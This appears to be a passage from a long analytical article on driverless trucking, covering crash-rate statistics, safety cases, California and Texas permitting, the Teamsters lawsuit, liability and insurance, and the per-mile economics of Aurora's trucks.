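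The group Impact NYC reported that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than New York's taxis and other for-hire vehicles but a significantly higher rate of serious ones. Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, calls that finding wrong. With only three serious Waymo crashes, a slightly different definition could change the rate several times over. Still, robotaxis replace professional drivers, and Waymo says no public data exist for a thorough comparison with them.

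### Aurora's zero

Aurora reported "zero Aurora Driver-attributed collisions" over its first 370,000 driverless miles. It did not define "attributed". Presumably the company counts a collision only if it judges that its driving system caused it.

This is a much narrower measure than Waymo's. If a car runs into the back of an Aurora truck, the crash may not count, while Waymo includes every such crash in its total. Jang found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, automated vehicles were hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle, so a company that counted only the crashes it had caused could leave out nearly nine in ten of these. Human crash rates include both kinds, so nobody can fairly compare Aurora's zero with them.

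The federal crash reports can be used to check this, since NHTSA's order covers trucks as well as cars and requires reports regardless of fault. One weakness is that the company involved writes the description of each crash, and Jang found signs that the wording matters. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other vehicle. A language model given only the companies' descriptions identified this in seven of them.

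Whether a crash counts against a driving system can depend on how its cause is attributed. In April 2022, a TuSimple truck with people aboard was driving itself on Interstate 10 in Tucson when it swerved left across the highway and hit a concrete barrier. Someone in the cab had switched the system on without restarting it properly, and it carried out a steering command that was about two and a half minutes old. TuSimple blamed human error, an explanation under which its system might have had no collisions attributed to it that day. Outside engineers objected that a driving system should never act on a command that old.

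Leaving out a crash can also be fair. In May 2022, another truck forced one of Waymo's test trucks off a Texas interstate, injuring the safety driver, and drove away. Blaming the driving system for that would be odd. But a good driver avoids some crashes that other people start, and a count of attributed collisions doesn't measure how well a system does this. Aurora could settle most of these questions by publishing a list of all its crashes alongside its mileage, as Waymo does.

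### How little 370,000 miles can prove

Even a perfect record leaves room for a high crash rate if the fleet hasn't driven far. Suppose a truck crashes λ times per mile on average, and that crashes are independent of one another. The chance that it drives N miles without a crash is:

P(no crash) = e^(−λN)

To find the highest crash rate that is still plausible after a clean record, set this chance to 5 percent. Then λN = −ln(0.05), which is 2.996, so:

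λ ≈ 3/N

If no events occur in N miles, the rule of three puts the upper limit on their rate at about 3/N, with 95 percent confidence. For Aurora's 370,000 miles, the limit is 8.1 crashes per million miles. The national rate is 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so Aurora's record can't rule out that its trucks crash more than twice as often as the average vehicle.

An average American driver would expect about 1.2 police-reported crashes in 370,000 miles and would have a 30 percent chance of having none. If half of such crashes were the driver's fault, the chance of having no at-fault crash would be 54 percent. Truckers probably do better still, because they drive mostly on highways. Aurora also had an observer aboard for nearly all of its 370,000 miles. The record is reassuring because a very dangerous truck would probably have crashed by now, but we can't tell from it whether the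 truck is safe or just ordinary.

Fatal crashes are much rarer than crashes overall, so their rate takes much longer to measure. In recent years, between 5,000 and 6,000 large trucks a year have been in fatal crashes in the United States, while large trucks have driven roughly 330 billion miles a year. That works out to 1.5 to 1.8 trucks in fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At the lower rate, a developer would need about 200 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its trucks are no worse than human truckers.

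Aurora says its busiest trucks are on pace for more than 225,000 miles a year. At that pace, 200 trucks would drive 45 million miles a year and take almost four and a half years to reach 200 million. Aurora's trucks together averaged 9,000 miles a week in the first half of 2026, and at that rate they would need more than 400 years. A fleet of 10,000 trucks at the faster pace could reach 200 million miles in about a month, but all 10,000 would have to be on the road first.

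This is the easiest version of the test because it assumes no fatal crashes. A single one, which a safe fleet could easily have, would raise the requirement from 200 million miles to about 316 million, even if another driver caused the crash.

| Fatal-crash rate of the driverless trucks | Fatal crashes expected in 200 million miles | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| Same as human truckers | 3 | 5% |
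| Half | 1.5 | 22% |
| One fifth | 0.6 | 55% |
| One tenth | 0.3 | 74% |

The right human rate to compare Aurora with is probably also below 1.5. Waymo's researchers found that human drivers' fatal crash rates across 50 American urban areas were 2.3 times higher on surface streets than on freeways. If truckers' rate on the interstates Aurora uses is half their overall rate, the required mileage doubles to 400 million. Waymo doesn't yet compare deaths separately because it considers 271 million miles too few for a significant result.

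Rates of less severe crashes will be measurable sooner. One of Waymo's early comparisons, which Jang describes, used 7.1 million miles and found 80 percent fewer injury crashes. Aurora's planned 200 trucks could drive that far in about eight weeks. By the middle of 2027, it could be possible to calculate a meaningful injury-crash rate for driverless trucks if the fleet grows on schedule, Aurora publishes every injury crash, and someone calculates a human rate for heavy trucks on the same highways. The new International trucks would drive most of those miles, and their hardware differs from that of the trucks that drove the first 370,000.

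### Safety cases, track tests and simulation

The crash record comes too late to help developers decide when to remove the driver, so they rely on a safety case. A safety case starts with a broad claim, for example that the truck is safe enough to drive between Dallas and Houston without a person. The developer lists the hazards that could make this claim false and makes narrower claims about each one, for example that the truck can still reach the shoulder after a steering motor fails. Each narrower claim needs evidence from analysis, track tests, simulation or supervised driving. Waymo has a safety case too, but it can also compare its crash rate after launch with what it expected from the safety case, which truck developers can't do yet.

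A track test can replace millions of ordinary miles. Suppose again that a truck meets a mattress once every 100,000 miles. A developer would have to drive 30 million miles to meet 300 of them, but it can put a mattress on a test track 300 times. If the truck avoids it every time, the rule of three puts the chance of failure at no more than 1 percent per encounter. At one encounter per 100,000 miles, that is at most one failure per 10 million miles.

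Even so, 300 tests might not be enough. If one such failure in seven killed someone, mattresses alone could cause about as many fatal crashes per mile as human truckers have from all causes. The calculation also depends on an estimate of how often trucks encounter mattresses, and it assumes that the tests resemble real driving. Tests on a dry track at noon are a poor guide to how a truck will handle a mattress at night in the rain.

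Simulation is cheaper and lets researchers vary the conditions as they like. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its own system in place of each driver. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. The 82 percent is better evidence of skill, because much of the perfect score comes from the system not speeding or drinking. Neither figure covers the kinds of crash that a driving system might cause but a person wouldn't.

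A simulator can also estimate a crash rate. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning part of Autoware Universe, a free driving system, in about 6,000 runs of simulated traffic. It crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as a human driver. The test is useful for finding faults, but it gave the planner exact information about its surroundings, so it left out perception mistakes, which may matter most for a highway truck. To include them, a simulator would have to reproduce how a stopped car 300 meters away appears through spray to a lidar on a shaking cab. If the simulated view is slightly too clear, the truck will seem safer than it is, and more simulated miles won't correct the error.

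### Kodiak's 93 percent

Kodiak AI is the only one of these developers that publishes a running score for its safety case. It defines this score, the "Autonomy Readiness Measure", as the percentage of claims and evidence in the case that are "materially complete". For driverless long-haul trucks, the score was 84 percent in February 2026, 86 percent in April, 91 percent in July and 93 percent at the end of August. If it kept rising by two points a month, as it did in August, it would reach 100 percent in mid-December, which fits the company's plan to launch by the end of the year.

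The 93 percent figure measures how much of the planned work Kodiak has finished. It doesn't mean that there is a 93 percent chance the truck is safe, or that the truck is 93 percent as safe as it needs to be. If the case has 1,000 items and 70 are still open, those 70 could be minor documents, or they could include the proof that the brakes work after a power failure. A plain percentage counts every item equally. Kodiak says the remaining work is mostly final engineering verification and validation, and tests at that stage can still show that part of the design has to change.

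The measure also can't include hazards that nobody has thought of. If Kodiak's engineers found 50 new hazards, the percentage would fall even though the truck hadn't changed and the company understood it better. A developer with a short, careless list could reach 100 percent quickly. A finished claim can also be wrong. Waymo had a safety case when it opened its freeway service, and its cars still drove into closed lanes.

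Kodiak's score helps outsiders follow its schedule, and publishing one every few months makes a delay harder to hide. To judge the truck, an outsider would need to see the claims themselves, the evidence for each, and the failure rate that Kodiak considers acceptable.

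## Permits, lawsuits and liability

California requires a developer to submit a safety case to the state before it tests on public roads. In Texas, a company that wants to run driverless trucks or taxis commercially signs a statement that its vehicles meet the law's requirements. This difference helps explain why driverless freight began in Texas, but much less why taxis came before trucks, because Texas allowed driverless trucks for years before any developer was ready to launch a service.

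### Texas: a signed statement

A 2017 Texas law allowed driverless vehicles to operate without a state permit, so Aurora didn't need one when it launched in May 2025. Later that year, the legislature passed Senate Bill 2807, which required state authorization. By the time the state began enforcing that requirement on May 28, 2026, Aurora had been hauling freight in driverless trucks for almost 13 months.

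Texas uses the same application for driverless trucks and robotaxis. According to the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, the company fills in an online form and acknowledges that each vehicle can obey traffic laws, has a recording device, complies with federal law, can reach a safe state if its driving system fails, and is registered and insured. It must also give the state police a plan with instructions for emergency crews on how to deal with the vehicle. The authorization is free and doesn't expire. The department has to approve any application that meets these requirements, and the law sets no minimum number of test miles.

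The driving system counts as the vehicle's operator while it is engaged, according to the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025). Police issue any traffic citation to the owner or the authorization holder. State trucking rules that make sense only for a human driver don't apply. Robotaxi companies must also follow the state's ride-hailing law, except for its four-door requirement.

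Aurora's Texas freight is much better protected from a sudden stop than Waymo's robotaxis are in California. Texas can suspend an authorization immediately if the company fails to update its paperwork, but for a safety problem, the state must first find that the vehicle is unsafe and has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. It must then give the company a reasonable time to fix the problem. If the company doesn't, the state issues a decision that takes effect within about three weeks. California barred Waymo from its freeways two days after the last of a series of incidents that had injured no one.

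### California: three permits

California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7* covers testing. Before a developer goes on public roads, it must test its vehicle under controlled conditions, show that it can pay $5 million in damages and submit a safety case. The first permit requires a safety driver. After enough miles, the developer can apply for a second permit, which allows testing without a safety driver. The DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8* covers the third permit, which allows commercial service.

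| Stage | Texas, car or truck | California, car | California, truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | No authorization | Permit and safety case | Permit and safety case |
| Before driverless testing | No minimum mileage | 50,000 miles with a safety driver | 500,000 miles with a safety driver |
| Before driverless commercial service | Signed statement and emergency plan | 50,000 driverless miles | 500,000 driverless miles |
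| Changing the terms of a commercial permit | Updated paperwork within 30 days | 25,000 more miles | 250,000 more miles |

A truck developer needs a million test miles in total, ten times as many as a car developer. Five trucks each driving 4,000 miles a week would take about a year to cover that distance. But up to 400,000 miles in each phase can come from other states, so a developer with enough experience elsewhere could finish its California miles with the same five trucks in ten weeks. At its pace in the first half of 2026, Aurora would log roughly 470,000 driverless miles a year, so it could probably cover the out-of-state miles from Texas alone, if the DMV accepts miles driven with an observer aboard.

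The mileage requirement is a weak test of safety. By the rule of three, a million miles without a crash would put the upper limit on the crash rate at three per million miles, barely below the national rate of 3.3. The DMV's own judgment matters more, because the agency must be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" before it allows commercial service. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Covington, notes that the rules don't define that term.

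Robotaxi companies need permission from a second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, to carry paying passengers. Trucking companies don't, but their driverless trucks face tighter limits on where they can go and what they can carry. The trucks must keep to specified routes and can use local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less only on a direct route between places such as terminals and warehouses. They can't haul bulk liquids in tankers, carry oversize loads or do household moves.

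### Twelve years without heavy trucks

California's first testing rules, in 2014, excluded vehicles over 10,000 pounds. The state gave Waymo its first permit to test cars with nobody inside in 2018, and Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022. Truck developers still couldn't test in California then, even with a driver at the wheel.

The legislature tried to make the exclusion of driverless trucks harder to lift. In 2023 it passed a bill to keep them off the roads, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, Insurance Journal reported. He called the bill unnecessary because the DMV already had the power to regulate such trucks. He vetoed a similar bill in 2024, and the DMV lifted the exclusion on April 28, 2026.

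In August, California gave Aurora and Kodiak its first permits to test self-driving heavy trucks, according to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026). Both permits require a safety driver. Kodiak received its permit on August 13, and its chief executive called the new rules "a major unlock for freight innovation" in Truckers News' *Kodiak receives permit for autonomous truck testing in California* (2026). By August 17, Kodiak had a handful of trucks running, mostly around its Mountain View office.

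California's long exclusion kept truck developers out of a large freight market and made it harder for those based in the state to test near their engineers. It probably didn't delay the first driverless truck service by much, because developers could work in Texas. Robotaxis grew in San Francisco even though they needed approval from two agencies, while trucks progressed slowly in Texas, which required almost nothing. PACCAR's request that Aurora put an observer in the driver's seat held the company back more than any Texas law did.

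### The Teamsters' lawsuit

Teamsters California (2026), which represents truck drivers and other workers, announced on August 5 that it was suing the DMV. In its petition in Alameda Superior Court, the union asks a judge to repeal the rules. It argues that the DMV avoided a legal duty to study and publish the economic effects of driverless heavy trucks and didn't properly weigh the danger to other road users. *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that the suit names several state agencies and could leave the next governor to balance labor's concerns against the technology industry's.

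Press reports differ on how many jobs the union says would be lost. Bonk (2026), in *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*, gives about 400,000, while the headline of Carscoops' *Teamsters Sue California Claiming Driverless Semis Threaten 200,000 Jobs* (2026) gives half that. California has roughly 200,000 heavy-truck drivers, so even the lower figure must either cover nearly all of them or include other kinds of work. The rules exclude tankers, household movers and oversize loads, so driverless trucks could not replace all of these drivers.

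The union could win its procedural argument without proving such a large loss. California requires a fuller economic study for any regulation with an expected impact above $50 million in a year, and this is presumably the requirement at issue. Fifty million dollars is the annual pay of about 830 drivers at $60,000 each. The state counts impacts until a year after the rules are fully in effect, so the argument depends largely on how many driverless trucks the DMV should have expected by then.

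The DMV says the rules improve safety and make companies more accountable. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), it took public comments for 45 days in spring 2025, then for two 15-day periods on later changes. These comment periods help answer a complaint that the DMV acted in secret, but they don't show that its economic study was adequate. The R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026) argues that the union once adapted to new technology and has now become obstructive. Even if that is right, it has no bearing on whether the DMV followed the law.

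The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026, and developers can keep testing in the meantime. If the union wins, the DMV would probably have to redo its study and adopt the rules again, which could delay truck developers in California by a year or more but wouldn't stop them elsewhere.

### Federal rules that assume a driver

No federal agency licenses driverless vehicles. A manufacturer certifies that its vehicle meets federal safety standards, and the states decide who or what may drive it on their roads. Two sets of federal rules still create problems, one mainly for robotaxis and the other for trucks.

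The vehicle standards refer to controls and displays used by a human driver. Waymo's cars and Aurora's trucks have kept their steering wheels and pedals, so they can comply. A vehicle designed without them, like Zoox's, may need an exemption, and one common type of exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer a year. In September 2025, the Department of Transportation announced plans to rewrite several standards for vehicles without manual controls, including those on gear selection, windshield wipers and lights.

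The rules for trucking companies require drivers to hold a commercial license, pass medical and drug tests, and limit their hours. In 2018, the department said its trucking regulator would no longer assume that a driver was human or aboard the truck. This allowed developers to treat those rules as irrelevant to driverless trucks. But the change didn't remove duties that someone has to carry out by hand, which led to the dispute over warning triangles. In 2019 and 2023, the regulator asked for comments on a broader rewrite of the rules, but it doesn't appear to have finished it.

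The AMERICA DRIVES Act, the 2025 bill in Congress that would allow warning beacons, would also let driverless trucks operate between states, overriding state laws that forbid them. If it passed, a Teamsters victory in California would matter much less. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* describes a second bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which would set federal safety standards for automated vehicles and strengthen NHTSA's authority. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill still pending when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

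Without a federal law, a driverless truck needs permission in every state it enters. Texas and Arizona law allow Aurora to haul freight without a driver from Fort Worth toward Phoenix, but its trucks would need a human driver to enter California. A robotaxi fleet rarely has this problem because it usually operates within one state.

Germany has had a national law covering both driverless trucks and robotaxis since 2021. The federal motor authority approves the vehicle, and a local authority approves the roads where it will operate. A human technical supervisor must be able to shut the vehicle down remotely and approve maneuvers it proposes. The same approval process applies to trucks and taxis, yet Germany has no driverless highway freight service, which is further evidence that legal permission alone isn't enough to get a service running.

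### Who pays after a crash

When a truck with a human driver runs into the back of a car, the injured motorist can argue that the trucker was careless and that the trucker's employer must pay. If the truck is driverless, the motorist has to show that a company was careless in some other way, such as by skipping a brake inspection, or that the driving system was defective. A defect claim can require expensive experts to examine the software. Texas law makes the driving system the operator, but the system has no money to pay damages, and the statute doesn't specify who must pay instead.

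Under transportation as a service, the developer runs the truck and charges for moving the freight. It is both the trucking company and the maker of the driving system, so it is exposed to both kinds of claim. Aurora is largely in this position while it owns its trucks.

Driver as a service splits these roles between the carrier and the developer, so the motorist would probably sue both, and perhaps the truck's manufacturer. The contract can require the developer to reimburse the carrier, but the motorist can still sue the carrier. The developer can also reimburse only as much as its insurance and cash cover, which is a serious concern for Hirschbach, given Aurora's losses.

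The carrier depends on the developer's permits too. In California, the manufacturer holds the permit even if someone else owns the vehicle. If the DMV suspended that permit, every customer's trucks would have to stop driving themselves, even if the carrier had done nothing wrong.

A robotaxi company that owns its cars generally has no separate carrier to share liability costs. Austin is one exception, because riders there book Waymo's cars through Uber. Texas treats the company whose app arranges the ride as the ride-hailing company, so Uber may have insurance duties even though Waymo supplies the driving. Robotaxi companies can also use their terms of service to send passengers' claims to private arbitration, as Uber does with its riders. Pedestrians and people in other cars haven't agreed to those terms, and they make up nearly all the people a truck could injure.

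German law gives an injured person a simpler claim because the vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is liable even if nobody was careless. When an automated system was driving, the limit on this liability doubles to €10 million for deaths and injuries. Under a driver-as-a-service contract, the carrier would usually be the keeper and would have to recover the money from the developer afterward.

### Insurance limits and jury awards

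American carriers that haul ordinary freight between states need only $750,000 of liability insurance, an amount that has not changed since the 1980s. A Texas robotaxi with a passenger needs $1 million, because the ride-hailing insurance rules apply to it. So the law can require less insurance for an 80,000-pound truck than for a car. California requires $5 million for testing either vehicle.

Jury awards can be far larger. In 2014, a pickup lost control on an icy Texas interstate, crossed the median and hit a truck belonging to Werner, now one of Aurora's customers. One child died and another was paralyzed. A jury found that the truck had been going too fast for the ice and awarded almost $90 million, and interest later raised the total above $100 million. The Texas Supreme Court threw out the award in 2025 because the pickup's loss of control had caused the crash. A company might leave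 such a crash out of its count of attributed collisions but could still spend years in court over it.

Manufacturers face large awards too, which matters because a driverless truck's developer supplies a product. In 2024, a St. Louis jury ordered the trailer maker Wabash to pay $462 million after two men died when their car hit the back of a trailer. A judge later cut this to about $120 million. Carmakers are also at risk, and in 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a fatal crash involving its driver-assistance system.

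Driverless trucks are harder to insure than robotaxis, mainly because their worst crashes do more harm and insurers have so little driverless mileage to estimate how often those crashes will happen. Waymo's robotaxis have driven enough miles to give insurers a reasonable basis for a price. For a driverless truck, insurers have to start with human truckers' claims and guess how much better or worse the driving system will be.

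American carriers pay roughly 10 cents a mile for insurance. At that rate, an insurer would collect $4.5 million a year in premiums on Aurora's planned 200 trucks, which would drive 45 million miles a year. A single $100 million award would use up 22 years of those premiums and exceed the $80 million a year that Aurora expects the trucks to earn. Insurers can spread such a loss across many customers, but few will want to cover all of it for a new kind of driver. Waymo has an advantage because its parent, Alphabet, makes more than $100 million in profit a day.

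## What a driverless truck saves and earns

At Aurora's planned price of about 85 cents a mile, a carrier would save 15 to 18 cents a mile on the driver, or $34,000 to $40,000 a year on a truck that covers 225,000 miles. It could gain more by running each truck for more hours than one driver can, though extra handling and empty miles would offset much of that gain. Aurora would need more than 5,000 trucks at that mileage for its revenue to match its current losses, before counting the cost of serving them.

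### The carrier's cost per mile

The American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), the trucking industry's research organization, surveys carriers' costs every year. In 2025 they averaged $2.336 a mile, the highest in the survey's history (ATRI, 2026). The breakdown comes from ATRI's *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026) and FleetOwner's *Trucking operational costs hit record $2.336 per mile, ATRI reports*.

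| Cost | Dollars per mile, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Driver wages | 0.818 |
| Driver benefits | 0.210 |
| Fuel | 0.482 |
| Truck payments | 0.283 |
| Repair and maintenance | 0.215 |
| Trailer payments | 0.121 |
| Insurance premiums | 0.106 |
| Tires | 0.050 |
| Tolls | 0.043 |
| Permits | 0.008 |
| Total | 2.336 |

The driver costs $1.028 a mile, or 44 percent of the total. Aurora's chief financial officer, David Maday, has told investors that the company plans to charge about $0.85 a mile to do the driver's job, though MarketBeat reports that this price is only indicative. Maday compared that price with the previous year's survey, which put the driver's cost at about $1.00 a mile. The 15-cent gap would save about $34,000 a year on a truck that covers 225,000 miles, the annual pace Aurora reports for the trucks it runs for Werner. With the newer driver cost, the gap is 17.8 cents and the saving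 is about $40,000. An average American truck covers only 85,991 miles a year, so the 17.8-cent gap would save its owner about $15,000.

Aurora's price seems to have gone up. In 2025 the company gave a range of 65 to 85 cents a mile, according to *Aurora Innovation at Canaccord Genuity Conference*, and by July 2026 it was aiming for more than 85 cents. At 65 cents, a carrier would save $85,000 a year on a truck that covers 225,000 miles.

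Carriers also pay their drivers very different amounts. Among fleets of 101 to 250 trucks, FreightWaves' *Trucking costs outpaced consumer inflation in ’25* gives average wages of 72.5 cents a mile for truckload carriers, which haul full trailers for one customer at a time, and 95.3 cents for specialized carriers. If both pay average benefits, an 85-cent fee would save truckload carriers about 8 cents a mile and specialized carriers about 31. But specialized carriers often use tankers or flatbeds, which are harder to run without a driver.

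Even 15 cents a mile is a lot in a business with such thin margins. Truckload carriers had an average operating margin of −2.3 percent in 2024, according to Soland's *US report shows surging non-fuel costs*. Taking 15 cents off that year's average cost of $2.26 a mile would have raised the margin to about 4.5 percent if freight prices had stayed the same. Prices would probably fall before long, because carriers compete on price and would pass much of the saving on to their customers, though the first carriers to adopt would keep the most.

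### Aurora's two contracts

Under transportation as a service, Aurora holds the operating license, controls the truck and insures it. It aims to charge more than $2 a mile, according to *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. Customers can try the technology cheaply because they don't have to buy anything. Two dollars is also less than carriers' average cost of $2.23 a mile in the cheapest region of the country.

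Aurora has to pay the truck's other costs out of that price. Without the driver, the average truck costs $1.31 a mile to run, so a $2.00 price would leave Aurora 69 cents. To keep 85 cents, it would have to charge $2.16 or run its trucks for less than the average carrier does.

Under driver as a service, where the carrier owns the truck, Aurora aims to charge more than $0.85 a mile. It earns less revenue per mile than under transportation as a service, but it doesn't have to finance thousands of trucks. Maday said on the July earnings call (*Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026) that Aurora expects every transportation-as-a-service customer to start adding trucks under driver as a service in 2027. Up to 500 trucks could still run under transportation as a service that year, according to Quartr's *Aurora Innovation (AUR) Q2 2026 earnings summary*.

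The split determines whether the carrier or Aurora benefits from a busy truck. Whichever company owns the truck keeps the gain from spreading the payments over more miles, but it also bears the loss if the truck sits in a yard.

### Driving hours and utilization

Federal rules let a truck driver drive for at most 11 hours, within a 14-hour working day, before taking 10 hours off. A driver must also stop driving after 60 hours on duty in seven days, or 70 in eight, although 34 hours off resets the count. A driving system has no such limits, and Aurora advertises "endurance far beyond hours-of-service limits".

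The rules matter most on long routes. The 1,000-mile trip from Fort Worth to Phoenix is longer than one driver can legally cover in a shift, according to AllMind AI's *AUR Q4 2025 Earnings Call*. At 65 mph, the drive takes more than 15 hours. With a 10-hour rest and a short break, a lone driver arrives after about 26 hours, while a driverless truck could arrive about 10 hours earlier. Carriers can already avoid the rest stop by having two drivers take turns, but that doubles the number of drivers per truck.

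A driver can legally cover the 600 miles from Fort Worth to El Paso in one shift, but a traffic jam can use up the spare time. Aurora says the route is hard to staff and hard for a driver to finish in a day. The legal limit on driving hours hardly matters between Dallas and Houston, because one driver can make the round trip in about eight hours and hand the truck to another driver for the night.

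Carriers also have to keep driverless miles out of their drivers' records. Samsara, which sells electronic logging devices, has added a feature that marks the stretches a truck drove itself, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*. The carrier can then file those stretches without counting them against any driver's hours.

Werner's driverless trucks cover 4,000 miles a week, which takes 67 hours at 60 mph. That is close to the most one driver could legally drive in a week while doing almost no other work. The average truck covers about 1,650 miles a week, or 28 hours of driving at the same speed. So most trucks run well below the legal limit for a single driver, and the rules can't be the main reason they stand idle. They also wait for loads, docks and repairs. According to ATRI, carriers had a significant number of trucks parked in 2025 because there wasn't enough freight.

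In 2025 Aurora said its system would nearly double truck utilization, according to AllMind AI's *Q1 2025 Aurora Innovation Inc Earnings Call*. A year later, it expected utilization to more than double. Werner's trucks already achieve this, driving 225,000 miles a year, or 2.6 times the average. But a carrier presumably gives its best loads to a new service it wants to test, and a fleet of thousands would have to take ordinary freight too.

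### How fixed costs fall

A truck's cost per mile is

c = F/M + v

where F is the cost that depends on time, such as the interest on a loan, M is the miles driven in a year, and v is the cost of driving one more mile, such as fuel. Raising M reduces only the first part.

Payments on the average truck come to about $24,300 a year. If they depended only on time, payments on a truck that covers 225,000 miles a year would be 11 cents a mile instead of 28, and the carrier would gain $39,000 a year, about as much as it saves on the driver. But trucks wear out with use. ATRI found that carriers whose trucks cover fewer miles a year tend to keep them longer, which suggests that mileage largely determines when a carrier replaces a truck. If half the payment depends on mileage, the gain falls to about $20,000.

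Driverless trucks may not increase the amount of freight each trailer moves. Truckload carriers had 3.0 trailers for every truck in 2025, so that a truck can pull one trailer while another stands at a dock. A truck that moves 2.6 times as much freight may need 2.6 times as many trailers.

A driverless truck might save fuel regardless of its mileage. Aurora claims an immediate fuel economy gain of more than 10 percent and a potential gain of more than 30 percent. A 10 percent gain would be worth 4.8 cents a mile, or about $11,000 a year. Some of the gain presumably comes from smoother, slower driving, which a carrier can also get from a human driver by limiting the truck's speed. The driving system's computers and cooling also use some fuel.

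### Empty miles and extra hours

A truck that drives more miles earns more only if someone pays for those miles. An empty mile earns nothing and costs the carrier about $1.60 in fees, fuel, maintenance and tires. For a truck that covers 225,000 miles a year, each additional 1 percent of miles driven empty costs about $3,600 a year. An extra 5 percent would cancel nearly half the saving on the driver.

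Driverless trucks may have more trouble finding return loads, because they can only take loads on routes their developer has validated. A human driver who delivers in El Paso can go wherever the next load is. Some freight runs in only one direction anyway. Detmar's trucks, for example, presumably reach the sand mine in Monahans empty.

Extra paid work has a similar effect. The saving of 17.8 cents a mile comes to about $43 on a 240-mile run from Dallas to Houston. If a driver or technician costs $40 an hour, one extra hour spent handing over the trailer, inspecting the truck or refueling it would use up nearly all of that. On the run from Fort Worth to Phoenix, the saving is $178, enough to pay for more than four such hours.

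This helps explain why Aurora wants to deliver directly to customers' sites. In an earlier trial with the food distributor McLane, Aurora's system drove the highway between Dallas and Houston, and McLane's drivers handled the local deliveries. McLane would have needed local drivers anyway, so the only drawback of a transfer is the time it adds. But on such a short route, the extra time can determine whether the carrier saves anything.

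A developer might reduce the extra work by, for example, having truck-stop staff fuel its trucks. *Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* describes a trial in which staff fill the tanks and Aurora's system drives the truck in and out. The staff would be notified when to expect the truck. A few minutes of a cashier's time cost far less than sending a technician, although the truck stop will charge for the service.

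The table adds up these effects for a truck that covers 225,000 miles a year. The assumptions below the first line are illustrative.

| Effect | Assumption | Gain or loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fee replaces the driver | $0.85 instead of $1.028 a mile | +$40,000 |
| Truck payments cover more miles | Half the payment depends on time | +$19,700 |
| Less fuel | 10 percent | +$10,800 |
| More expensive truck | $50,000 over 1 million miles | −$11,300 |
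| Extra paid work | One $40 hour every 500 miles | −$18,000 |
| More empty running | 5 percent of all miles | −$18,000 |
| Total | | +$23,000 |

On these assumptions, the carrier would earn back the extra $50,000 in about a year and a half, within the one to two years Otto promised for its kit in 2016. But the result depends heavily on mileage. With the same per-mile assumptions, a truck that covers the average 85,991 miles gains only about $1,400 a year, so a carrier has little reason to buy a driverless truck unless it can keep it much busier than an ordinary one.

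The table leaves out insurance because its price for a driverless fleet is so uncertain. A 50 percent change in the average premium would raise or lower costs by about $12,000 a year.

### What the developer earns

Aurora would receive about $191,000 a year from a truck that covers 225,000 miles at $0.85 a mile. Its operating loss in the first quarter of 2026 was $244 million, or $976 million at an annual rate, which equals the yearly revenue from about 5,100 such trucks. The second-quarter loss was $266 million, which equals the revenue from about 5,600 trucks on the same basis.

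Those trucks would also cost something to serve. If the annual loss is L, the price per mile is p, and serving each mile costs the developer s, the number of trucks needed to break even is

N = L / (M × (p − s))

The cost s includes the driving system's hardware, remote assistants, roadside help and whatever insurance the developer provides. The table uses the second-quarter loss at an annual rate.

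| Miles per truck per year | Income per truck | Trucks needed if service costs nothing | Trucks needed if service takes half the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 225,000 | $191,000 | 5,600 | 11,100 |
| 150,000 | $127,500 | 8,300 | 16,700 |
| 85,991 (average truck) | $73,000 | 14,600 | 29,100 |

The developer depends on busy trucks as much as the carrier does, because it earns nothing from a parked truck. The estimate assumes that the rest of Aurora's spending stays the same. That spending could fall once the system is mature, since research and development made up $195 million of the first quarter's costs. But Aurora still has to add routes, learn to drive in snow and support new truck models, so a sharp cut seems unlikely soon.

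In the second quarter, Aurora's existing service brought in $2 million and had direct costs of $7 million. Aurora has the staff and equipment for a much larger fleet than the small one it runs now, so these figures are a poor guide to what a few thousand trucks would cost per mile.

Stock analysts expect the necessary growth to take several years. *Aurora Innovation poised for sharp revenue takeoff through 2030* (Jain and Rajput, 2026) gives a consensus forecast of 12,248 trucks and $2.4 billion in trucking revenue by 2030. That is about $196,000 a truck, close to the income from 225,000 miles at $0.85. If half of the total revenue went to serving the trucks, the other half would exceed Aurora's current annual loss by a little over $100 million. But the company had accumulated losses of $5.4 billion by March 2026, so its earlier investors would still be far from getting their money back.

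Aurora is aiming for positive free cash flow in 2028, according to Quartr, which means taking in more cash than it spends, including on equipment. It expected to use $190 million to $220 million a quarter in 2026 and ended June with nearly $1.2 billion in cash and investments. At the middle of that range, the money would last until late 2027. Aurora can also sell new shares, as it did in the second quarter for $215 million, but each sale leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of any eventual profit.

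Aurora's revenue in 2027 will probably cover only a small part of its costs. The 150 percent increase that FleetOwner reported in October would bring revenue to about $200 million if the starting point was the $80 million a year Aurora expects from its first 200 trucks. That $80 million works out to $400,000 per truck, so 500 trucks under transportation as a service would also earn $200 million.

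### Hardware costs

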